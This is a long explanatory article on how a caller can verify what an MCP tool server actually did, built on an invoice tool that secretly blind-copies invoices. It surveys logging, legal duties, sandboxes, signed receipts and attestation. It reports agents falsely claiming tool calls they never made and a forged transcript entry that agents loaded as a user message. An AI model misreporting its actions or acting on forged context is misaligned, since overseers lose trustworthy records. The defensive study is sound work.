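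Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends replacing its log messages with OpenTelemetry and, for local servers, the standard error stream, a text channel that programs use for diagnostic output. These replacements probably suit operators better. OpenTelemetry can carry far more detail than MCP's log messages, but it sends that detail wherever the operator chooses, normally to the operator's own store. MCP's log messages went to the caller, and according to the migration table in MCP's Python documentation, "nothing in-protocol" replaces them.

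### What a shared identifier leaves open

The operator doesn't have to cooperate when a caller sends "traceparent". It can ignore the value, or record its work and keep the records to itself. W3C also allows a service to restart the trace by replacing the caller's identifiers with new ones, but asks services to do this as little as possible. In all three cases, the studio's own trace shows one span with nothing beneath it.

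The recording flag does not bind the operator either. W3C calls the flags recommendations because callers may abuse them, callers may have bugs, and the operator may be handling far more traffic than the caller. W3C does address the studio's situation, with an example that operators can choose to follow. In it, a hosted service uses the flag to record exactly those requests that its customer also recorded, so that the customer can investigate any of them.

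The records then have to be brought together, because the studio and the invoicing company may use different monitoring products, and matching identifiers do not move data between them. Google solves this by writing spans into the customer's own project. An operator could also send spans to an address that each customer supplies, but it would then have to manage a credential for every customer and make sure that no customer receives another's spans.

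A simpler option is for each company to keep its own records. When the client complains, the studio sends the invoicing company the trace identifier and asks what happened. The company can then find the right call without guessing from times and invoice numbers. This requires no shared store and discloses nothing about calls that nobody asks about. But the studio has to wait for an answer, which gives the company time to decide what to include in it.

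The hardest problem for this view is that an operator writes its own record. A company that adds a blind copy by mistake will probably log it like any other recipient, but one that does so to harvest billing details can leave it out of the span. The trace tree will still look complete, because nothing in a trace indicates that a span is missing. A signature would not help, since it protects only what the operator chose to write. Honest operators can also fall short, because their logs sometimes fail or omit the field that matters. Trace context does not specify what a tool should record, although there is a proposal for a standard search trace.

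Operator records are therefore most useful when the operator and the caller want the same thing, such as faster calls or an end to duplicate emails. If the studio suspected the operator of misconduct, it would need evidence from someone else, such as the mail service, which has its own record of the recipients.

### Legal duties

A law or a contract can require the operator to record and share its tool's work. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general logging duty for AI, but its main logging rules cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. These include many systems for hiring and credit scoring, and some AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even in an area the Act lists, such as hiring, a system may not count as high-risk if it does not profile people and, for instance, performs only a narrow procedural task. An agent that sends invoices would almost certainly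 not count as high-risk.

Suppose instead that a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants, and the agent calls another company's tool to check their qualifications. Article 12 of the Act requires the ranking system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its use. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use, but not for hiring systems. It therefore does not specify whether the logs must cover the qualification tool's requests to universities and databases, and a seller could argue that recording the call and its result is enough.

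Article 25(4) applies more directly to the tool's operator. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose tools, services or components the system uses. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. If the seller of the ranking agent needs the qualification tool's logs to comply, the agreement should cover them. According to the Act's preamble, suppliers should not have to compromise their trade secrets, so an operator has some grounds for withholding details.

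The article exempts third parties that make tools available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. This could matter a great deal, because many MCP servers are open source. Someone who publishes a server's code for others to run seems clearly exempt. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that runs open-source code as a paid service, and that company would hold the logs.

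Article 26(6) covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. An employer using the ranking agent must keep any of the agent's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The employer controls its own trace but normally not the qualification tool's logs, so the article does not require it to obtain or keep those logs. To get them, the employer has to negotiate with the seller or the tool's operator.

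None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for listed uses such as hiring, but the EU postponed them in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Data protection law may help the studio sooner. If the studio is in the EU and its invoices contain personal data, the invoicing company is probably its processor, meaning it handles that data on the studio's behalf. Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires a processor to get the customer's written authorisation before engaging another processor, such as the language model provider in the example. The processor must also allow audits and give the customer the information needed to demonstrate compliance.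 The studio could use these rules to get a list of the companies that may receive its invoices, but the list would not show which of them received invoice 1047.

To get these records, the studio needs a contract that requires the company to provide them. A useful contract would require the company to accept trace context, record every recipient and every attempt to send, keep the records for a year, and produce them within a few days when the studio supplies a trace identifier. A large customer can probably get terms like these. A design studio paying a small monthly fee will usually have to accept the company's standard terms, so for small customers the operator's standard practice matters more than the right to negotiate.

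### What operator logging costs

Storage is the most obvious cost. W3C warns that recording every request becomes prohibitively expensive under heavy traffic, which is why many systems keep only a sample. A few hundred typical calls are enough to show where delays occur, but a sample is a poor way to investigate one particular call. If the invoicing company kept a random 1 in 100 traces, the studio would have a 99% chance of finding nothing about invoice 1047. The company could keep every span that involves an email and sample the rest, since it presumably sends far fewer emails than it makes internal requests.

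Letting callers decide what to record creates a security problem. W3C warns that if a public service records every request flagged for recording, an attacker can overwhelm it with tracing work, run up its monitoring bill, or forge identifiers so that unrelated records collide. An operator can reduce the risk by honouring the flag only for logged-in customers and limiting how much each can make it record.

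The identifiers also create a privacy risk. An agent that calls five companies' servers in one trace gives all five the same trace identifier. Two of them could compare records, discover that they had served the same run, and draw conclusions about the customer. W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical, and for most businesses it is probably right. A law firm whose agent consults a medical database and a court records service might disagree. It could protect itself by restarting the trace for each outside company, but it would then need its own table of which identifier each company received.

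Baggage needs more care because it can carry readable labels. If the studio put its client's name in baggage to make its own traces easier to search, the name could reach the invoicing company and, through it, the mail service and the language model provider.

The contents of the spans are a larger privacy risk than the identifiers. A span that holds the invoice and its recipients puts another copy of personal data in a system that engineers open every day. If the company also sends the span to the studio, that makes two extra copies to protect and eventually delete. Recording the recipients and the mail service's message number, but not the invoice, avoids much of this risk and still lets the studio investigate a complaint.

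Confidentiality limits what the company can share more than what it can record. Its spans could reveal its suppliers, its prompts to the language model and the weak points of its systems. Before exporting them, the company can replace names with general labels such as "mail service" and keep the full version for its own engineers. However, the labels would hide which language model provider received the invoice, and a studio that has promised its clients confidentiality may need to know that.

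Most of these costs fall on the operator, while the customer gets much of the benefit. An operator will record enough to run its own service and fix its own failures. Recording more than that, and sharing it, will probably depend on whether customers ask for it and are willing to pay.

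## The case for watching the tool from outside

Instead of relying on the operator's records, a caller can gather its own evidence of what a tool did.

The studio has five ways to do this, and how well they work depends mostly on who runs the server. Suppose the invoicing company also publishes its server as a package, which the studio can run on its own machine with its own mail account. The package behaves exactly like the company's remote server, including sending the blind copy. The table shows which methods would reveal the extra recipient.

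| Method | Studio runs the server and uses its own mail account | Invoicing company runs the server and uses its own mail account |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that records MCP messages | No | No |
| Sandbox with a network log | Only if the log holds the decrypted request to the mail service | No |
| Mail service's audit log | Yes | No, because the studio cannot read it |
| Reading and pinning the code | Yes, if the package's code contains the address | No |
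| Checking the outcome after the call | Yes, if the check compares the full list of recipients | No |

### A gateway between the agent and the server

A gateway is a proxy that forwards messages between host applications and MCP servers. Docker's *MCP Gateway* describes an open-source example. When an agent calls a tool, the gateway finds the right server, starts it in a container if necessary, adds any credentials it needs, forwards the request and returns the result. The gateway logs tool calls by default.

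A gateway can record only messages, although Docker promises "full visibility" of AI tool activity. For invoice 1047, it would record the arguments and the line "Invoice INV-1047 sent.", both of which the host application already has. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) likewise criticise MCP traffic monitors for missing behaviour that appears only inside the tool's process.

A second copy of the messages is still worth having because the host application may have a bug that drops spans, or somebody may have turned off its tracing. Some applications also bypass the official SDKs and their built-in tracing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes one that builds its own "tools/call" messages and writes them directly to the server process. A company that routes all its agents through one gateway gets a single log in one format. The agents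 cannot edit this log, and the gateway could sign it to make later changes detectable. The log will still lack any call that bypasses the gateway, such as a provider-hosted search or an MCP call that OpenAI makes itself.

### A sandbox with a network log

A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a program, and whoever controls it can record the program's connections. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) describes a sandbox for MCP servers, including an email server. Each server runs in a container, and an interceptor records the HTTP requests it makes to outside services. For the local invoice server, a log like this could show the template download, the request to the language model provider and both attempts to reach the mail service.

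The obvious objection is encryption, because without decryption a network log contains little more than addresses, times and amounts of data. SandScope, built by Tan and colleagues, records blocked connections only as a host and a port. The blind copy would not add a line to such a log, because it goes to the same mail service in the same request as the invoice. Blocking unknown destinations would not stop the blind copy either, since the server needs the mail service to do its job.

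The studio controls the container, so it can partly overcome this by installing its own certificate there and sending the traffic through a proxy that decrypts it. Some programs reject such certificates, so the connection fails and the studio has to decide whether to trust the program without a readable log. Where decryption works, the log will contain the invoice and possibly the mail password, so it needs at least as much protection as the mailbox.

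A sandbox can also help test a server before anyone relies on it. SandScope puts marked values in files, environment variables and tool arguments, runs the server, and looks for those values in its replies. It completed a basic scan for 35 of 100 repositories. Tan and colleagues re-ran 33 of these in a second pass, and 12 returned a marked value. However, an echoed argument counts, and many harmless tools echo their arguments. The second pass also skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest side effects, such as writing or deleting. That is sensible when running a stranger's code, but it means the tools with the most serious side effects get the least testing. It would probably exclude "send_invoice", for example.

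None of this works for a remote server, because the studio has no process to put in a sandbox, and its network log would show only an encrypted connection to the invoicing company. Docker's gateway accepts remote servers, but only containerised servers run in isolation. With provider-hosted tools, the log would show only the connection to the model provider.

Running a package locally does not always solve the problem, because many local servers are thin wrappers around somebody's API. If the invoicing package just forwards each request to the company's computers, the network log records nothing useful past that point.

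### The upstream service's audit log

The mail service's log shows who received the invoice, and the server's author cannot edit that log. After a fake package impersonating the mail service Postmark was found copying users' emails, Postmark told those users to check their email logs.

Google's *Gmail log events* describes such a log. A company's administrator can search sent messages and see the message identifier, the app that acted, whether the app was impersonating a user, and the recipient's "envelope" address. Mail servers use the envelope address for delivery, so a blind-copied recipient should appear there even though the message's visible headers omit them. According to Google's *updates to gmail log events* (2025), programs have also been able to read these events since 2025, so the studio could store them beside its agent's trace.

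The search requires administrator rights and does not cover messages that have been deleted from the Trash folder, so a server with permission to delete mail might be able to hide what it sent. Gmail can also record whether an agent took an action, but it does not support agent details for message delivery events.

The larger limit is that the mail log belongs to whoever owns the sending account. In the original example, the remote server used the invoicing company's mail credential, so the log belongs to that company. The studio could insist on a service that sends through the studio's own Gmail account. Google's *OAuth log events* would then record that somebody had authorised the app, and the Gmail log would cover its messages. But the studio would have to give an outside company access to its mail in order to watch that company more closely, which is unwise if the studio already suspects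 it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a fuller record of the call itself. Its audit service, CloudTrail, logs each authenticated call to the AWS MCP Server with the caller's identity, the exact request parameters, the response and the execution time. AWS operates both the tool and the upstream service, so the log is independent of the agent but not of the operator. Joining the log to a trace also takes some care because tool names can differ. A tool that the client lists as "aws___retrieve_skill" appears in CloudTrail as "retrieve_skill", so a search for the full name would miss it.

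### Shared credentials

An upstream log can record what happened but name the wrong actor. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that if an agent uses the bookkeeper's login, every later log will attribute the agent's actions to the bookkeeper. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists two other causes of confusion: an agent may serve several people without recording whose task it is doing, or the organisation may never have linked the agent to an accountable person.

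An MCP server can also forward its caller's access token to another service, whose log then records the server's actions as the caller's. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers for this pattern and, after correcting for false alarms, estimated that about 0.54% have it. A studio using one of those servers could find the blind copy recorded under its own name in its mail log.

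Better credentials would fix much of this. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that identify both the person who delegated the task and the agent performing it, for instance with the standard "act" field. The upstream service can then log both. AWS has a partial version for its managed MCP servers. Requests that arrive through them carry a marker that customers can use in access rules.

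Shared credentials do not hide the extra address, though. Even if the log attributed the action to the bookkeeper, the studio would still learn that a second person received the invoice and could investigate.

### Reading the code and pinning it

If the studio runs the server itself, it can read the code first or run automated checks on it. A line that blind-copies a fixed address is easy to notice in a small package, but much harder to notice if the server downloads its settings each time it starts, because the address may then appear nowhere in the code.

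A review applies only to the version reviewed. Pinning a package means naming an exact version, or a digest computed from its contents, so that the same code runs every time. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 agent setups in public GitHub repositories. Of the 1,063 that configured MCP servers, 24.5% left at least one server package unpinned. A typical entry is "npx -y @scope/server", which names the package but no version, so a later installation may fetch different code. The repositories were not a random sample, and the study looked at configuration files, not at what ran.

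Pinning the server does not necessarily pin the other packages it uses. To pin those as well, Kapner and colleagues recommend a lockfile, which lists the exact version of every package. The studio then has to review updates before accepting them, or go without their security fixes.

With a remote server, the studio can pin only the address, and even that can change. Kraishan compared successive versions of 8,900 servers in the official MCP registry and found that 40.6% had changed a description or a destination while keeping the same identifiers. That figure overstates the problem because it counts any rewritten description, and 36.4% of the servers had rewritten theirs. It is more worrying that 370 servers, or 4.2%, moved their remote endpoint to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the client can distinguish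 a migration from a takeover.

Kraishan suggests that clients remember a server's host from the first use and warn the user if it changes. This is easy and worth doing, but it will not detect new code at the old address. According to *ETDI* (2025), clients also typically do not recheck a tool's full definition before each call. A stricter client could compare the definition every time, but a server can add a blind copy without changing the definition.

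Published source code doesn't help much either. Kraishan could retrieve code for only 66.3% of the registry's servers, and a company that publishes its code may run different code on its own machines.

### Checking the outcome

The studio can also ignore how the tool works and look at what changed. *LedgerAgent* (2026) requires the agent to make a separate read call after each successful write to observe the new state.

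*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a verifier for every action. The verifier reads a database or an API and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". "Unknown" is necessary because some systems take a while to show a change. The verifier can then check again, which is safe because it only reads. A verifier that checks too little may accept a half-finished job, while one that is too strict may trigger a needless retry, which would send the studio's client another invoice.

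Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, use a more formal check, published in January 2026. It borrows from Hoare logic, a method from 1969 for proving that programs are correct. Each tool *t* gets a contract of this form:

```
{P} t {Q}
```

P is the precondition, which must hold before the tool runs. Q is the postcondition, which must hold before the system accepts the result. ToolGate keeps a state S, a typed list of facts it has accepted so far. P depends on S alone, while Q depends on S and the tool's reply r. A contract for "send_invoice" might be:

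- P(S): S contains an invoice number and the client's address.
- Q(S, r): r names the invoice in S, and its error flag is false.

If P fails, ToolGate does not call the tool. If Q fails, it discards the reply, leaves S unchanged and tries another tool. In one worked example, a weather tool reports "success" and returns 72 degrees and sunny for New York. The contract also requires the humidity, so ToolGate rejects the reply and gets a complete one from a second tool.

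These checks help agents complete tasks. On three groups of MCP tasks, an agent using GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time on average with both checks, 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions. Postconditions rejected 11.8% of tool calls. More than half of those rejections, 6.3% of all calls, were for empty replies, which often arrive with a success code.

But a check on the returned value cannot reveal an undeclared effect. Suppose "send_invoice" runs twice from the same state S, first emailing only the client and then adding the blind copy. Both runs return the same reply r, so Q(S, r) has the same value for both, whatever Q is. Requiring the reply to list the recipients would not change this, because the server could omit the second address.

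Liu and colleagues' contract for a file-listing tool has the same limit. It checks the returned list against the file system as S describes it, not against the disk itself.

Rejecting a tool's reply also does not undo the call. ToolGate's state stays as it was, but any email the tool sent has already gone out. Trying a second tool is harmless for a weather lookup but could bill the client twice for an invoice.

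A verifier that reads the mail log has the information that ToolGate's postcondition lacks, but it also needs the right check. A check that the client received invoice 1047 would pass even if a stranger received it too. The studio has to compare the full list of recipients with the one address its agent supplied. Even then, it will find only the kinds of effect it thought to look for, in systems it can read. It would miss the copy of the invoice in the company's storage, which meets neither condition.

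### The cost of watching

These methods vary a lot in the resources they need. Pinning a version takes a minute. A gateway needs some computing power (Docker's gives each server one processor and 2 GB of memory by default) and somebody to maintain it. Checking outcomes adds at least one read for every write, and more if the system is slow to update. Reading code takes the most resources, since a skilled person has to do it and start again with each new version.

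The studio could skip lookups and check only the calls that send something, change something or spend money. If its invoices go out through its own Gmail account, a daily script could compare the recipients in Gmail's log with the addresses in the agent's trace. The script would take an afternoon to write and would probably catch the blind copy within a day or so. If the invoices go out through the company's account, none of these five methods will get the studio that list of recipients, however much it spends.

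## The case for signed records of tool calls

If invoice 1047 never arrives, the studio will want to show that the invoicing company reported it as sent. The company could answer that the studio edited its own trace. A trace is normally a file or database entry that anyone with write access, often including the agent, can change later. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out that an agent's own process writes its transcript to files that the agent's tools can modify. When three command-line agents resumed a session, all three loaded a forged entry as a message from the user.

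Supporters of signed records want a signed receipt for every tool call because they think a record is worth more if neither the agent nor anyone who handles it later can forge or alter it.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a 32-byte value. Changing one character changes the value, and finding a second text with the same value is infeasible in practice. If the studio stores the hash of the company's reply and somebody later changes "sent" to "queued", the hash of the altered reply will not match the stored one. But a forger who can also replace the stored hash can compute a new one that matches.

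A signature prevents this with a secret key. There are two common methods:

```
HMAC:        t = HMAC(key, message)
             check: recompute t with the same key

Public key:  s = Sign(private key, message)
             check: Verify(public key, message, s)
```

HMAC uses one shared key, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. This is enough if the studio only wants to catch its own model inventing things. To convince the client or a court, the studio needs a public-key signature, because it can give out the public key without letting anyone else sign.

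### A receipt for invoice 1047

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that uses HMAC. The agent's software executes each tool call and signs a receipt with a key that the language model never sees. With Basu's fields, the receipt for the invoice would look like this:

```
id:            r-83
tool_name:     send_invoice
input_hash:    SHA-256 of the arguments
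output_hash:   SHA-256 of the reply
result_count:  1
facts:         {invoice: "INV-1047", status: "sent"}
timestamp_ms:  1796119200000
duration_ms:   2000
signature:     HMAC-SHA256(id | tool_name | input_hash |
                           output_hash | timestamp_ms, key)
```

Suppose the agent now tells the studio that invoice 1047 has gone out, and cites receipt r-83. The studio's software can check this as follows:

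1. It looks up r-83. If no such receipt exists, the agent invented the call.
2. It recomputes the signature from the five signed fields and the key. A different result means that somebody changed one of those fields.
3. It compares the agent's message with "facts". An agent that wrote "invoice 1074" would fail here.
4. It hashes the reply stored in the trace and compares the result with "output_hash", which reveals any later edit to the reply.

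Basu's formula leaves out "result_count" and "facts", so somebody could change either without invalidating the signature, although the paper lists the result count among the protected fields. Signing the whole receipt would fix this.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios with simulated tool outputs, in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. Basu had inserted an error into a correct agent response in 1,200 of them and left the other 600 clean. NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses and took about 12 milliseconds per response. The best alternative, a small trained classifier, detected 68% with 10% false alarms.

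NabaOS detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented sources. The test used equal numbers of six types of error. The detection rates for the six types average about 87%, so the overall rate of 91% is probably a little high. Basu acknowledges that real agents may also make subtler errors than the ones inserted for the test.

Responses that NabaOS marked "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the errors came from incorrect tool output, which a receipt cannot detect. Because Basu simulated the tools, the 1.3% error rate does not show how often real tools return false data.

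### Signing in a separate process

NabaOS keeps the signing key in the agent's software, where a malicious plugin might steal it. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves signing into a separate proxy between the host application and a local MCP server. The proxy signs with a private key and removes that key from the settings it passes to the server. It also links the receipts with hashes, so deleting or reordering entries in the middle of the log breaks the chain. Deleting the newest entries would leave a shorter but valid chain, so the studio should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

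Each receipt records separately whether the call ran and whether it succeeded:

| What the proxy receives | Ran | Succeeded | What the studio should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal result | Yes | Yes | Nothing, if it trusts the server |
| A result with the error flag set | Yes | No | Check whether an email went out |
| A protocol error, such as invalid arguments | No | No | Correct the request and try again |
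| No reply, because the server crashed | Yes | No | Check whether an email went out |

If a trace marked the last three rows only as errors, the studio couldn't tell when a retry risks a duplicate invoice. The proxy uses the server's error codes to determine whether a call ran. If a code is unfamiliar, it treats the call as having run, which is the cautious choice. But a server could send the email and then return "invalid arguments", which normally means the call didn't run.

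In Maxwell's tests, the proxy classified all 40 calls correctly, ten for each row of the table, and the checker rejected all 200 altered receipts. So the signing works as designed, at least with test servers.

Comparing the agent's message with the receipts is harder. Maxwell's software judged 93.2% of 250 test messages correctly, but 100 of the messages came from chats without any tools, where every claim to have done something was false. On 60 live messages from agents using the proxy, it flagged 25 of 26 false claims but also 13 of 34 honest messages. Seven of those 13 reported that the agent had tried something and failed, so an agent that honestly says it couldn't send an email might be flagged.

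The proxy works only with servers that communicate over standard input and output. The studio would need a local bridge to use it with the invoicing company's remote server. Like the unsigned gateways, the proxy records only the messages that pass through it.

### Who should sign

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) argues that the service receiving the call should sign the record, because it handled the call and the agent does not hold its signing key. In Figuera's protocol, Sello, the invoicing company would hash the request and the reply, add a status and a time, and encrypt the record so that only the studio can read it. It would then sign the record and publish it in a public log, where entries can be added but not changed without detection. An optional field could hold the list of recipients.

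The signer determines who can check a receipt and what it proves:

| Signer | Who can check the signature | What it proves | Who could still sign something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host application, with HMAC | Holders of the shared key | The model did not invent this call or reply | The studio |
| Separate proxy | Anyone with the proxy's public key | The proxy's operator vouches for these messages | Whoever runs the proxy, usually the studio |
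| Tool operator | Anyone with the operator's public key | The operator acknowledges this request and this reply | The operator |
| Model provider, with current features | Only the provider | The provider's model produced this reasoning or tool request | The provider |

In a dispute with the invoicing company, the company's own signature is the most useful, because the company could not later deny having replied "sent". *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format that also lets the caller sign the same record, so neither side could claim the other had made it up.

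Sello's receipts are small and quick to process. Each one is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 milliseconds to check, not counting the time to send it to the log. The obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero, since services have little reason to issue receipts. A log could also hold twenty matching receipts and return only ten. Those ten would pass every check, and the studio would not know that the others existed.

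Sello mainly protects an honest owner from a dishonest agent or whoever hosts it, and relies on at least some of the services being honest. The studio has the opposite problem, because it trusts its agent but doubts the tool.

### What a signature on "sent" leaves open

Like ToolGate's checks, a receipt cannot distinguish two runs that return the same reply. It contains the same input and output hashes whether the server emails the invoice or only queues it.

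A valid signature on "sent" therefore shows what the server replied, but not what it did. This is true for every signer in the table. Maxwell accepts that a lying server produces "a validly signed false receipt".

An operator's signature can still discourage lying. If the company signs a list with one recipient and the mail service's log contains two, the studio can prove the company's statement was false. But to do that, the studio needs access to the mail log, which the receipt doesn't provide.

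### Running known code in protected hardware

Attested execution is a way to check that a company really runs the source code it publishes, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains the mechanism. For the invoicing company it would work like this:

1. The company loads its server into an enclave, an area isolated by the processor that even the machine's operating system cannot read or modify.
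2. The platform computes a measurement, which is a hash of the exact program image in the enclave.
3. The hardware issues an attestation, a signed document that contains the measurement and traces back to the chip's maker.
4. The studio builds the published source code itself, computes the measurement it expects and compares the two.

If the measurements match, the studio knows which code handles its invoices and can check whether that code sends a blind copy. This gives the studio evidence about what happens between the call and the reply, which a receipt does not provide.

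The studio still has to read the code, because attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is harmless. As with a local package, the server may load an address at runtime that doesn't appear in the code. The attestation also doesn't cover delivery, because the mail service runs outside the enclave.

Signed software packages have a similar limit. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed text-recognition tool that kept documents from earlier calls and added them to its next permitted request. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the addresses a tool can contact, missed the leak in every trial because the destination was allowed. The paper's defence gives a fresh copy of the tool only the data that each destination may receive. The researchers detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, but the defence requires callers to run the tool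 themselves.

At least two working projects apply attestation to MCP. Archestra's *attestable-mcp-server* page describes a server that sends its attestation as the client connects. The client can check that the server is running the code GitHub's build service produced, and a developer can reproduce the expected values locally.

AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*, a developer preview released in June 2026, instead puts a gateway in the enclave. The gateway checks each call against the customer's rules and issues a signed receipt for the session. The tool server stays outside the enclave, so for the invoice, the receipt is equivalent to one from a proxy with a better-protected key. The software can also run without special hardware, but then its receipts are signed without hardware proof.

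An attestation made at connection time can go out of date if the company later replaces the server. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks the server's attested state again just before a protected call runs. The full system blocked all six types of misuse in an agent test, while attestation at connection time blocked none. The comparison is a bit unfair because several of the six, such as calling the wrong tool, have little to do with which code is running.

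In a separate, more informative experiment, Ding and colleagues varied how old an attestation could be and simulated attacks between the check and the call. The system blocked every attack with a limit of 50 milliseconds, 60% with a limit of 500 milliseconds, and none with a limit of 5 seconds.

Their system raised the 95th-percentile response time by 25.7%, from 12.20 to 15.34 milliseconds, but the main tests simulated the attestation. Real hardware can take much longer. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) measured about 0.05 seconds per attestation on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on a machine without a cloud provider's software, and *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.16 seconds for a virtual machine with a graphics processor. The studio would barely notice an extra second on an invoice, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls would slow down considerably.

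The studio also has to trust the chip's maker and often the cloud provider. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes Microsoft's attestation service as "a proprietary black box", with customers trusting Microsoft's signature instead of checking the hardware's attestation themselves. Cloud attestation does give some assurance that the machine is in a guarded data centre rather than an attacker's laboratory.

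### Proving what a website served

If the studio later wants to prove which VAT rate a government page showed, saving the connection's data is not enough. HTTPS uses TLS, an encryption protocol in which both ends hold the same session keys, so the studio could have forged the page, just as anyone with an HMAC key can forge a receipt.

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, solve this with TLSNotary, software that adds a third party called a notary. The studio and the notary must set up the connection together, but only the studio can read the page. At the end, the notary signs a commitment, which works much like a hash, to the whole exchange. The studio can then reveal selected parts of the exchange. *TrustedARI* (2026) gives the example of proving that an age field is above 18 without revealing anything else. The website doesn't have to change anything.

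The same method should work for the "sent" reply, because the studio reaches the company's remote server over HTTPS. It would give the studio much of the benefit of an operator's receipt without the company's cooperation. But the proof would again cover only the reply, and Grigor and colleagues assume that the remote service behaves as specified.

Provider-hosted search is a worse fit, because the provider, rather than the studio, connects to the website. The studio could notarise only the response it gets from the provider, and the text of the search results in that response may be encrypted, as it is in Anthropic's.

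Grigor and colleagues timed notarised and direct calls to five language models, using short messages. The first notarised call took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long as a direct call. By the 32nd message of a growing conversation, notarised calls took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long. The public notary they used accepted at most 4 KB of outgoing and 16 KB of incoming data per session, and many web pages are larger than that. Their own notary allowed 64 KB each way.

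A proxy in an enclave is faster, adding at most 18% in the same test, but it handles all the traffic unencrypted, including any passwords. Anyone who checks a notarised page also has to trust the notary, so a notary run by the studio would not convince the invoicing company.

### What the large vendors offer

In September 2026, Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated how ready 20 methods of governing AI in use were, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS dated May 2026. Four of the methods bear on tool records:

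| Method | What the vendors offer | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Signing of tool calls and reasoning | Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, and Google signs reasoning and tool requests. OpenAI and AWS have no equivalent. | Currently deployable |
| Attested model calls | Google and AWS offer enclaves, but none of the four vendors offers attested calls through its model API. | Near-term |
| A certificate that ties each output to its input and model | None | Requires research and development |
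| Records of retrieved sources | All four return sources or citations, without protection against later changes. | Currently deployable |

The "currently deployable" rating for signing means only that a commercial building block exists, and a second rater placed the method one step lower. Anthropic and Google use their signatures to check that a developer has returned earlier model output unaltered. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rejects a request if a required signature is missing. Outsiders cannot verify these signatures, and Ansari notes that no vendor has deployed a version that they could check.

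As Ansari describes them, the signatures also cover only the model's output, not what a tool returned. If the invoicing company does not issue receipts, the studio can get signed evidence of the line "Invoice INV-1047 sent." only by signing it in its own software or having a notary take part in the connection.

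## How often tools do things they do not declare

Even if the reply is signed, the studio can infer what a tool does only from the description it reads before the call and the reply it gets afterwards. This may be enough if descriptions are nearly always accurate. A studio that reads "emails an invoice to a client" could then assume that the tool sends one email to one client and does nothing else that matters.

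*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) compares the descriptions of thousands of tools with their source code.

### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues treat a tool as a pair, T = (D, C). D is what the model sees: the tool's name, input format and description text. C is the code. Φ stands for the tool's functions and Ψ for its effects on its surroundings, each in a claimed and an actual version. A tool is inconsistent if:

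```
(Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act)  or  (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)
```

A tool's functions must match its description, and the tool must have no undeclared effects. It may declare an effect that it never causes.

The definition covers seven subtypes. Most of the examples below concern a tool with the description "Search local files by name."

| Group | Subtype | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched functionality | Undeclared: the code does more than the description says | It also searches cloud storage |
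| Mismatched functionality | Overclaimed: the code does less | The description promises local and cloud search, but the code searches only local files |
| Mismatched functionality | Misclaimed: the code does something else | It deletes the file |
| Mismatched functionality | Ambiguous: the description is too vague | "Process local files" |
| Undeclared side effect | Resource overconsumption | It indexes the whole disk first |
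| Undeclared side effect | State mutation | It opens the folder's permissions to every user |
| Undeclared side effect | Data leakage | It uploads the search query to a remote server |

If the description of "send_invoice" mentioned only an email to the client, the blind copy would count as data leakage. Sending the invoice to a language model provider to generate a covering note probably would too. The hidden time-out would not count, because it is neither a function nor an effect.

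### A checker that asks opposite questions

The researchers' program, DCIChecker, collects the tool's main function, the project's own functions that it calls up to three levels down, and sensitive operations such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares this code with the description:

1. A direct prompt asks whether the two are consistent.
2. A reverse prompt asks whether they are inconsistent.
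3. If the answers differ, even if only on the subtype, a third prompt gives the model both explanations and asks for a final decision.

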